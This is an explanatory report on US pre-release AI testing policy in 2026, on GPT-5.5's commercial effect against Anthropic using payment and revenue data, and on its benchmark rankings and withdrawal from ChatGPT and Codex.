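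Many critics worry most about political control. Dean Ball, who advised the Trump administration on AI before becoming a critic, was quoted in a *Fortune* article by Roytburg and Nolan as saying that the country had had an "informal" licensing regime since Mythos, with no consistent rules. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab called it a "backdoor" regime built from existing legal powers. Without published criteria, officials could favor one company over another, and the company that lost out would have no way to appeal.

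This last objection applies more to the improvised system of June 2026 than to required testing itself. A law could set out which tests a model has to pass, how long the review may take and where a company can appeal, which is roughly what Anthropic asked for. Such a law would not satisfy people who think any licensing is too heavy a burden, and it would not ease the shortage of testers.

### A rulebook that the public can't read

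The White House finished the voluntary framework by its August deadline but did not publish it. Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that it showed the document to companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on August 4. The companies were not allowed to scan or photograph it.

The known details come from people who attended or heard about the meetings. Axios's sources said that the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose national security risks, but doesn't clearly define either condition. Open models are excluded, even though AISI estimated in July that the best of them were only months behind in cybersecurity. Various officials share the review, so no single agency is responsible for it. The government encouraged companies to submit models as close as possible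 to the public version, which makes the results more relevant to customers but leaves less time to fix problems. There is no process for telling the public about incidents caused by unreleased models, according to Axios's *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026).

The secrecy drew complaints from groups that usually disagree. Americans for Responsible Innovation said that a rulebook for protecting the public can't work if only technology companies know what is in it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who objects to heavy regulation, expected something "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach, according to *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026). Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* describes fears that companies outside the meetings would not volunteer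 for a review they knew so little about.

There may be good reasons to keep the cyber test itself secret, since publishing it could help developers train for it or show attackers what to try. Those reasons don't apply to basic facts like who conducts a review and how long it lasts.

### What rules now hold?

Congress has considered several ways to replace the voluntary system. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would override state AI laws for three years, and a safety group criticized the draft as too weak (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan then co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put oversight under a civilian-led federal framework. She argued that the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus", according to Nolan.

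Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would give AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm, and would let the government block unsafe models. Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the draft would also override state laws. The groups behind the September letter oppose overriding state laws in exchange for federal rules, and want states to remain free to set stricter ones. The next day, Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) found no consensus in Congress and a president still opposed to regulation. In October, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released her own principles, which include a federal role in testing.

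These were the main American rules and proposals as of October 2026:

| Rule or proposal | Status | Effect on a new model |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's agreements | In force with five developers | CAISI can test it before and after release but can't block it |
| June 2 order and its framework | Complete but unpublished | The developer can choose to give the government up to 30 days' access |
| Export controls | Used against Anthropic in June, then lifted | The Commerce Department can require a license for access by foreigners |
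| State laws in California, New York and Illinois | Enacted | The laws deal with transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting |
| Senate draft | Under negotiation | The government could block the model if it is unsafe |

AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws. Of the federal powers in the table, only export controls have taken a leading model off the market, although they were not designed for testing AI.

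It is less clear whether the British institute, AISI, will be able to test future models before release. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) lists as an open question whether the American framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. AISI has since tested GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, so it still has access to OpenAI's models, but no published American rule guarantees it access to the next one before release.

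## Did GPT-5.5 help OpenAI win business customers from Anthropic?

GPT-5.5 probably increased OpenAI's revenue from existing business customers, but there is no clear sign that it won many businesses away from Anthropic. In a large set of payment data, the share of American businesses paying OpenAI stayed flat in the two months after the model's release, while the share paying Anthropic rose. OpenAI's revenue grew by 18% that quarter and Anthropic's by about 144%. Too much else changed in the same weeks to isolate the model's effect from the published figures.

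### Why both companies wanted business customers

Businesses usually bring AI companies more revenue than consumers do. OpenAI and Anthropic were also preparing to sell shares to the public, and investors treated business adoption as a key measure, according to Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026). Anthropic depended on businesses more heavily than OpenAI, which also had ChatGPT's consumer subscriptions. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* reported in June that businesses supplied over 80% of Anthropic's revenue and that more than 1,000 of them spent over $1 million a year.

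Anthropic's strength was coding. In February it said that Claude Code, its coding agent, had annualized revenue above $2.5 billion, more than double what it was at the start of the year. Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026) puts Anthropic's total annualized revenue at $14 billion, so Claude Code accounted for at least a sixth. The number of customers spending over $100,000 a year had grown sevenfold in a year.

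Programmers matter so much because other office workers spend little. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's October IPO prospectus indicates that people who don't write code spend an average of less than $75 a month on its Claude Enterprise plan. A company that switched its engineers from Claude Code to Codex would therefore take most of its spending away from Anthropic.

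### How OpenAI pitched the model

OpenAI aimed GPT-5.5 at paid work, promising at launch that customers could hand over a "messy, multi-part task" without managing each step. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.5, claims it can navigate your messy prompts* (2026) describes the release as a key step toward making Codex part of everyday work, and as important because Anthropic had just launched Opus 4.7.

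At the launch, OpenAI also announced that ChatGPT had 9 million paying business users. Goldman suggested the company hoped such numbers would counter a growing belief that it had fallen behind Anthropic with large customers. The 9 million are individual people, so the figure can't be compared with Anthropic's counts of companies.

The Bank of New York tested GPT-5.5 alongside early versions of rivals' models. Its chief information officer, Leigh-Ann Russell, praised the quality of GPT-5.5's answers and its "impressive hallucination resistance". The second point is surprising because GPT-5.5 guessed far more often than Claude on the AA-Omniscience test. The difference may be that a model has less need to guess when it works from documents the bank supplies. The bank had more than 220 uses for AI and was trying several companies' models, so its praise doesn't mean that it dropped Claude.

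### Did more people use Codex after the launch?

Codex was growing quickly before GPT-5.5 arrived, and the growth in users slowed afterward. These are OpenAI's counts of weekly users:

| Date in 2026 | Weekly Codex users | Time since the previous count |
|---|---|---|
| Early March | over 1.6 million | – |
| March 31 | over 2 million | about 4 weeks |
| April 8 | 3 million | 8 days |
| April 21 | 4 million | 13 days |
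| June 2 | over 5 million | 6 weeks |

The March figure comes from Fortune (2026), which credited the earlier GPT-5.3-Codex with more than tripling the number of users. *Codex at Four Million* (Vaughan, 2026) gives the dates for the next three figures. OpenAI reset users' limits when Codex reached 3 million users and again at 4 million, which gave people extra use and probably encouraged some to try it. The last count is from OpenAI's *Codex is becoming a productivity tool for everyone* (2026), which adds that about 20% of users were office workers and that this group was growing more than three times as fast as developers.

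Axios' report on Anthropic's February results says that Claude Code's weekly users had doubled since the start of the year, but it gives no total, so the two agents' user numbers cannot be compared directly.

Revenue from Codex grew much faster than its number of users. On May 1 OpenAI posted on X that GPT-5.5 was its strongest launch yet, with API revenue growing more than twice as fast as after any earlier release and Codex revenue doubling in under seven days, according to Newsquawk. Codex had only a little over 5 million weekly users by June, so that number can't have doubled in the same week. Existing users must have spent more, or more of them must have started to pay.

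The doubled token price explains part of this, because existing customers who moved from GPT-5.4 usually paid OpenAI more for the same work. OpenAI's post also gave no starting figures, and a small amount is easier to double than a large one.

### What the payment data recorded

Ramp, a company that handles business expenses, publishes a monthly index of the share of its customers that paid each AI company by card or invoice. The Decoder points out that the index doesn't measure how much businesses spend, and that most of Ramp's customers are American.

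| Month in 2026 | OpenAI | Change in points | Anthropic | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April, original method | 32.3% | −2.9 | 34.4% | +3.8 |
| April, implied by the revised method | 39.6% | – | 38.5% | – |
| May | 39.5% | −0.1 | 41.0% | +2.5 |
| June | 39.5% | −0.1 | 42.4% | +1.4 |
| October | 40.6% | 0 | 44.8% | +1.1 |

The April result made headlines because Anthropic passed OpenAI for the first time. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption* reports that Anthropic's share had quadrupled in a year, while OpenAI's had risen by only 0.3%. But customers could use GPT-5.5 for only the last eight days of April, so the month's figures mostly reflect the market before its release.

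OpenAI's share fell steeply in April and was flat in May, the first full month with GPT-5.5. Ramp changed its method with the May figures to capture more spending by large companies, so the apparent improvement may not be real. It could also mean that the new model kept customers from leaving. Ramp's *How much does it cost to be AI-pilled?* (2026) describes a sample of more than 70,000 businesses, in which a change of 0.1 percentage points is about 70 companies.

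The revision also makes it less certain when Anthropic took the lead. Subtracting May's changes from May's shares gives April figures of 39.6% for OpenAI and 38.5% for Anthropic, which would mean Anthropic did not pass OpenAI until May. But Ramp described Anthropic as "remaining the leader" that month.

Anthropic's lead then grew. It was 1.5 points in May and 2.9 in June, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and 4.2 in October. If GPT-5.5 drew many businesses away from Anthropic, others must have replaced them even faster.

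### Most customers did not have to choose

A company can start using Codex without giving up Claude. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) found in May that 52% of businesses paying either company paid both. If that figure applies to the April index, the overlap follows from the two shares. Let *u* be the share of businesses that paid at least one of the two. Adding the companies' shares counts the overlap twice, so:

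34.4% + 32.3% = *u* + 0.52*u*

This makes *u* about 44%. Of all the businesses in the index, about 23% paid both companies, 12% paid only Anthropic and 9% paid only OpenAI. So roughly two-thirds of Anthropic's customers were already paying OpenAI.

GPT-5.5 could change how those businesses divided their spending without changing OpenAI's or Anthropic's share in the index. A business like SemiAnalysis, whose engineers started using Codex alongside Claude, would raise OpenAI's share if it had not paid OpenAI before, but it would still count as an Anthropic customer.

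Ramp also reported that 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched from another AI vendor. Because so many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic, "switched" may often mean that they moved only some of their work.

Customer counts are also a poor measure of revenue when a few customers spend so much. Kharazian (2026) reports in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that by October, 1% of businesses supplied 80% of the revenue that OpenAI and Anthropic got from Ramp's customers. Engineering teams made up 72% of the spending that Ramp could assign to a department. OpenAI could have gained a lot of revenue from a few hundred software companies with almost no change in the adoption index.

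### Did OpenAI's revenue catch up?

Revenue includes sales to those large customers, but also to consumers. Anthropic's figures come from its filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as summarized in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) and *Anthropic files for Nasdaq IPO with $16.3bn in first-half revenue* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI is private, so its figures come from its executives and people who spoke to reporters.

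| Quarter of 2026 | OpenAI's revenue | Growth | Anthropic's revenue | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–March | about $5.7 billion | – | about $4.7 billion | – |
| April–June | about $6.7 billion | 18% | $11.6 billion | about 144% |
| July–September | $10 billion | nearly 50% | $17 billion | about 47% |

The first row is calculated from later results. Subtracting Anthropic's second-quarter revenue from its first-half revenue of $16.29 billion leaves $4.7 billion. Dividing OpenAI's second-quarter revenue of $6.7 billion by 1.18 gives $5.7 billion. The 18% growth rate comes from 东方财富网's *OpenAI三季度营收环比增近50%至100亿美元 企业业务单季翻倍* (2026), a Chinese report on an interview with OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar.

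The two companies count sales differently, so their growth rates are a fairer comparison than their totals. Anthropic includes everything customers pay for its models through cloud partners, while OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports. If a customer paid $100 and the cloud company kept $20, Anthropic would record $100 and OpenAI might record $80.

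GPT-5.5's effect should be easiest to see in the second quarter, when it was OpenAI's leading model for about ten of the thirteen weeks. Yet OpenAI grew much more slowly in that quarter than in the next. Anthropic's annualized revenue passed $30 billion in early April and $47 billion in May, according to company statements collected by Willison (2026). Annualized revenue, also called run rate, is usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12, so Anthropic's monthly revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to about $3.9 billion.

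That rise continued earlier growth. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* lists $9 billion at the end of 2025, $14 billion in February and $19 billion in March. GPT-5.5 did not stop the growth, though it may have slowed it. OpenAI's 18% revenue growth might also have been even lower without the new model.

The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* describes a rebound from slower growth and credits newer models and business products. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) also credits aggressive price cuts. GPT-5.6 became generally available on July 9, so GPT-5.5 was OpenAI's newest model on sale for only the first few days of that quarter. But some companies take months to approve a new supplier, so a few that tested GPT-5.5 in May may have started spending heavily in July.

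Friar said business revenue had doubled from the second quarter to the third and now made up half the total. If both figures cover the whole quarter, business revenue rose from about $2.5 billion to $5 billion and accounted for three-quarters of OpenAI's revenue growth. She credited coding, cybersecurity products and Dots, a line of AI assistants for companies.

Even this did not visibly take business away from Anthropic. OpenAI took about 37% of the two companies' combined revenue in both the second and third quarters, down from 55% in the first. Both companies were mostly selling more to a growing market. Price competition did cost Anthropic some revenue. The company told investors that lower prices for new models and contract discounts had reduced its third-quarter revenue by about $600 million compared with the second.

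### What else changed in April and May?

At least five other changes could have moved customers in one direction or the other:

| Change | Which company it probably helped |
|---|---|
| Claude had outages, tight usage limits and complaints about quality | OpenAI |
| OpenAI offered free extras on Codex and reset its usage limits | OpenAI |
| OpenAI announced a partnership with Amazon's cloud business, AWS, on April 28 | OpenAI |
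| Anthropic reset usage limits in April and then arranged more computing power from SpaceX | Anthropic |
| Anthropic released Opus 4.7 a week before GPT-5.5 | Anthropic, though Ramp found that its latest model update tripled token costs for prompts with images |

Several of these should have helped OpenAI even without a new model, which makes its flat share in May less impressive. But Anthropic's troubles came partly from strong demand for Claude, which it lacked the computing power to meet. A customer who hit a Claude usage limit in early May and opened Codex instead might have done so even if Codex had still run GPT-5.4.

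Ramp listed Codex's lower cost and how easily customers could switch among the threats to Anthropic. The lower cost fits GPT-5.5's medium setting, which matched Opus 4.7's index score for about a quarter of the cost. It fits less well with GPT-5.5's token price, which was double GPT-5.4's and may have led some existing GPT-5.4 customers to look for something cheaper.

A good test would track how much the same businesses spent each week on GPT-5.5, older OpenAI models and Claude. It would also need to compare them with similar businesses that lacked access to GPT-5.5, but OpenAI's paying business customers all got access at nearly the same time. Summerville's OpenRouter study included only customers who had mainly used GPT-5.4, so it provides no evidence about customers leaving Claude.

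### Anthropic's share offering

Anthropic filed its prospectus on October 26 and sold shares to the public in November. It raised $81 billion in the largest initial public offering ever, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026).

The prospectus gave the first detailed count of Anthropic's larger customers. More than 11,900 organizations and heavy individual users had each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September 30. The prospectus did not show how many of them also paid OpenAI.

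Buyers of the shares got little control. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single share with 50.1% of the general vote. A trust whose members have no financial stake elects most of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must weigh its stated mission and the people its conduct affects against shareholders' profits.

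OpenAI's price cuts may have won business customers, but they did not make the company profitable. Anthropic was in a stronger financial position. Excluding stock-based pay and some charitable charges, it had an operating profit of 15% of revenue in the third quarter. OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, or 109% of revenue. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's judgment that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability".

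Anthropic's growth has been expensive. Without those adjustments, it had an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the second, mainly because it bought computing power on costly short-term contracts. It has committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure.

### OpenAI's growth stalls

OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, the same as two months earlier and about 20% below its internal target. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) attributes these figures to a Wall Street Journal report based on anonymous sources. A 20% shortfall implies a target of roughly $62 billion.

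Quarterly revenue can still grow when the annualized figure is flat. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $12.5 billion in the fourth quarter, 25% more than in the third, because most of the earlier growth came late in the third quarter. This estimate is rough because OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates the annualized figure.

The Journal partly blamed GPT-6.2's poor reception, and Landymore added that customers had not increased their spending. One early tester praised GPT-6.2's computer use but recommended Anthropic's Opus 5.5 for coding. OpenAI said its advertising business was growing rapidly and it saw new opportunities in cybersecurity. It plans to sell shares to the public in 2027. Anthropic's shares were 45% above their offer price on December 4.

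Anthropic's growth was also slow. Kharazian found that businesses' spending on tokens rose 2.1% for OpenAI and 0.5% for Anthropic in October, while the average price per token fell 21%. He expects more pressure on prices from SpaceXAI, whose share of Ramp's businesses rose from 4.1% to 6.3% that month.

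## How long did GPT-5.5 stay on top?

GPT-5.5 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index for five weeks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 passed it on May 28, 2026, scoring 61.4 to GPT-5.5's 60.2. Artificial Analysis later rebuilt the index with harder tests, which lowered GPT-5.5's score to 38. OpenAI withdrew the model from ChatGPT and Codex on October 14, less than six months after its launch, but kept it in the API.

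### The models that overtook it

| Date in 2026 | Index version | First place | Leader's score | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 23 | 4.0 | GPT-5.5 | 60.2 | 60.2 |
| May 28 | 4.0 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.4 | 60.2 |
| June 10 | 4.0 | Claude Fable 5 | about 65 | 60.2 |
| June 16 | 4.1 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 55 |
| August 6 | 4.1.1 | Claude Opus 5 | 63 | – |
| September 4 | 4.2 | Claude Fable 5.1 | – | – |
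| Later in September | 4.3 | Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra | 53 | 38 (probably this version) |

Opus 4.7 had trailed GPT-5.5 by 2.9 points, and Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a gain of 4.1 points for Opus 4.8. Under the approximate April weights, office tasks (GDPval-AA) and command-line work (Terminal-Bench Hard) each contributed about 1.1 points, τ²-Bench Telecom 0.5 and IFBench 0.2. Scores on three other tests barely changed, so most of the rest must have come from Humanity's Last Exam and the physics test CritPt.

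GPT-5.5 kept its lead over Claude on Terminal-Bench Hard, IFBench and CritPt. Its clearest loss was on GDPval-AA, where Opus 4.8's rating was 121 points higher, giving Opus an expected win rate of about 67%.

GPT-5.5 was also cheaper and faster to run. In June, Artificial Analysis put the average cost of a task in its index at $0.99 for GPT-5.5 and $1.78 for Opus 4.8, and the time spent generating text at 3.7 and 6.4 minutes, respectively. The two models were then about a point apart on the index, so GPT-5.5 remained the better value for many customers.

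Claude Fable 5 took first place in June, nearly five points ahead of any other company's best model. The 65 in the table is an estimate, calculated by adding this lead to GPT-5.5's score. Anthropic soon took Fable 5 offline because of the Commerce Department's export order, leaving Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 as the two highest-scoring models customers could use.

### Why did the score fall from 60 to 38?

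Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.5 (Xhigh)*, the model's results page, lists a score of 38, compared with a median of 27 for similar models. It doesn't name the index version, but the tests at the top of its list match version 4.3. The version history published by Artificial Analysis records these changes:

| Version | Start in 2026 | Removed or replaced | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.1 | June | IFBench, Terminal-Bench Hard, τ²-Bench Telecom, the first GDPval-AA | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking, GDPval-AA v2 |
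| 4.1.1 | August | None | New models to grade three tests, and an updated τ³-Bench Banking |
| 4.2 | September | GPQA Diamond | AA-Briefcase, GDP.pdf |
| 4.3 | September | Terminal-Bench 2.1, τ³-Bench Banking | Terminal-Bench 4.0, AutomationBench-AA |
| 5.0 | October | GDPval-AA, SciCode, AA-LCR, Humanity's Last Exam, the first CritPt | FrontierCode 2.0, Terminal-Bench-Science, HLE-Diamond, the hardest part of CritPt v2 |
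| 5.0.1 | November | None | Improved grading for CritPt v2 |

None of the ten tests from April remains in its original form. A few have descendants in the current version, such as AA-Omniscience v1.1.

In June, Artificial Analysis wanted more weight on agent tasks and harder problems that would separate the best models. It then held back further changes during the summer's major launches to keep scores stable. By September, it thought the field was moving so fast that it introduced parts of version 5 early. Tests with private questions or answers, which are harder to game, rose from 20% of the weight in version 4.1 to 40% in version 4.2 and 45% in version 4.3.

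Scores fell because the new tests were much harder. GPT-5.5 had scored between 76% and 94% on τ²-Bench Telecom, IFBench and GPQA Diamond, which together accounted for about 18 of its 60 points in April. None of the three counted after September 4.

GDP.pdf, which joined the index that day, has 100 tasks based on long professional documents. A model gets credit for an answer only if it meets every one of the grading criteria, of which there are about 13 per task. If a model met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about a quarter of the tasks:

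0.9^12.75 ≈ 26%

The best model in September, GPT-6 Astra, scored 33.2%.

AA-Briefcase also lowered the score because of how the company converts its ratings. Models work on business projects that span several weeks and include thousands of files, and they get Elo ratings from comparisons of their results. The scale fixes GPT-5.5 at medium effort at 1000, which the index converts to 25% however useful the model's work is. The index uses the same formula for GDPval-AA, where GPT-5.5's rating at xhigh effort had converted to about 64% in April.

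The average cost of running GPT-5.5 on an index task also rose, from $0.99 in June to $2.63 on the later results page. The price per token stayed the same, so the newer tasks must have required more tokens, which fits their greater length and difficulty.

### How the gap with Claude Fable 5 changed

GPT-5.5 also fell relative to other models. Its scores can be compared with Claude Fable 5's on three versions:

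| Index version | Claude Fable 5 | GPT-5.5 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | about 65 | 60.2 | nearly 5 |
| 4.1 | 60 | 55 | 5 |
| 4.3 | 50 | 38 | 12 |

If the 38 is from version 4.3, Fable 5 lost 10 points between June and September and GPT-5.5 lost 17, probably because harder tasks gave the stronger model more chances to pull ahead. Fable 5 also ran with a fallback model, which was Opus 4.8 in June. If Anthropic later changed the fallback, that could explain a small part of the change in scores.

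GPT-5.5's rank fell mainly because newer models overtook it. Only Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 were ahead of it in June. In the results for version 4.3, Artificial Analysis named at least eleven models that scored above 38. Four of them had downloadable weights: GLM-5.3, GLM-5.3 Flash, Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8.

The score of 38 can't be compared with scores from version 5 either. In November, Artificial Analysis reported 36 for both Meta's Muse Ember and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Those scores don't show that either model is weaker than GPT-5.5, because many of the tests had changed again. To handle this problem on his website, Raschka stores the date with each set of scores and checks the index version before he updates them.

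### GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's replacement for GPT-5.5 came after Anthropic's challenge. OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9, following the preview that the government had requested. Until then, GPT-5.5 had been OpenAI's newest generally available main model for 11 weeks, more than twice as long as it led the index.

The three sizes of GPT-5.6 were called Sol, Terra and Luna. These are the results for OpenAI's models on version 4.3, with GPT-5.5 at xhigh and the others at max, their highest listed setting:

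| Model | Index score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 53 | $3.26 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 47 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | $1.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 38 | $0.18 |
| GPT-5.5 (probably this version) | 38 | $2.63 |

The comparison with Luna, OpenAI's smallest GPT-5.6 model, best shows how quickly GPT-5.5 lost its value. Five months after GPT-5.5's launch, Luna matched its score for about a fifteenth of the cost. OpenAI's *Белешке о издању* (2026), a Serbian version of the company's release notes, records an 80% price cut for Luna on July 30, which accounts for part of the difference.

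OpenAI regained a share of first place with GPT-6 Astra, which tied Claude Fable 5.1 at 53 on version 4.3. Astra had been second to Fable on version 4.2, before version 4.3 replaced two of the tests. The change also widened Astra's lead over GPT-5.6 Sol from four points to six. Astra scored 59.1% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, 19.2 percentage points above Sol. That test has a weight of 10%, so it accounts for almost two points of Astra's lead.

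Astra and Fable 5.1 had equal scores, but Astra was better at command-line work and at automating tasks across business software, while Fable 5.1 did better on AA-Briefcase and scientific programming. Fable 5.1 cost $7.63 per task, more than twice as much as Astra. The next highest scores were 51 for Claude Opus 5 and 50 for Claude Fable 5. All of these models have newer rivals, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

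### The withdrawal in October

In mid-September, OpenAI announced that it would remove GPT-5.5 from ChatGPT, ChatGPT's Work mode and Codex on October 14. *GPT5.5将于10月14日下线* (2026), from the Chinese business outlet 财经网, reports that the decision covered every subscription plan and that OpenAI told Codex users to switch to GPT-5.6 Sol or GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 was available in ChatGPT for 174 days. OpenAI's later help page, *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, describes the GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 families and no longer mentions GPT-5.5.

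Developers with their own API key could still use GPT-5.5 in their programs after the withdrawal, according to Дорошенко's article on a Ukrainian technology site, *OpenAI відправляє GPT-5.5 «на пенсію» через пів року після релізу*. Дорошенко expects OpenAI to end that access eventually. Artificial Analysis now marks GPT-5.5 as deprecated and recommends GPT-5.6 Sol, but it still lists GPT-5.5 at its original price and uses it as one of three models that grade AA-Briefcase.

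OpenAI had treated GPT-5.4 in much the same way. In a July 31 notice, it gave Codex users a month to replace that model, but kept it available through the API and in Codex sessions that used an API key. In both cases OpenAI told customers to check their saved settings, custom agents and scheduled tasks, since any of these might still specify the old model.

### What did users object to?

*永别了，GPT-5.5* ("Farewell, GPT-5.5"; 凤凰网, 2026) collects complaints from users and developers, many of whom had spent months adjusting their prompts to GPT-5.5. A prompt that reliably produces correctly formatted data on one model may not do so on another, so a company that switches models has to repeat its tests.

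One engineer warned that the withdrawal could break agents overnight. Some systems call a backup model when the main one is slow or has reached a usage limit, and they would fail if that backup disappeared. The risk was smaller than the article suggests, because systems that used the API directly could still call GPT-5.5. It was greater for people who ran agents or scheduled jobs in Codex through a ChatGPT account. Users had about four weeks' notice, although the article says there was no transition period.

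Some subscribers called the change a hidden price increase because they expected newer models to use up their allowances faster. The complaint fits GPT-6 Astra better than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra cost much more per token than GPT-5.5, though an average task on the index cost only 24% more. Sol's promotional price was lower than GPT-5.5's.

Other users cared less about price than about having a choice. They preferred a familiar tool that behaved consistently to a better one that kept changing, and worried that a conversation could move to another model without clear notice. A similar switch had already happened in ChatGPT before October. In the OpenAI forum post *Why did 5.5 Medium switch to 5.6 Sol?*, ShaggyBeats complained of choosing GPT-5.5 to save money and getting the more expensive GPT-5.6 Sol without warning. A reply explained that Sol now powered the Medium, High and Extra High settings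 on eligible plans, while GPT-5.5 Instant remained the default for quick answers.

OpenAI has not given a detailed reason for the withdrawal. 凤凰网 suggests that the company needed the computing power for newer models, which is plausible because each model in service takes up chips and staff time.

OpenAI soon decided to retire GPT-5.6 too. On November 24, Blake (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6* that users were objecting to its removal from ChatGPT and considered its replacement, GPT-6.2, inferior. People who had followed OpenAI's advice and moved to GPT-5.6 Sol in October therefore had to prepare for another move within six weeks.
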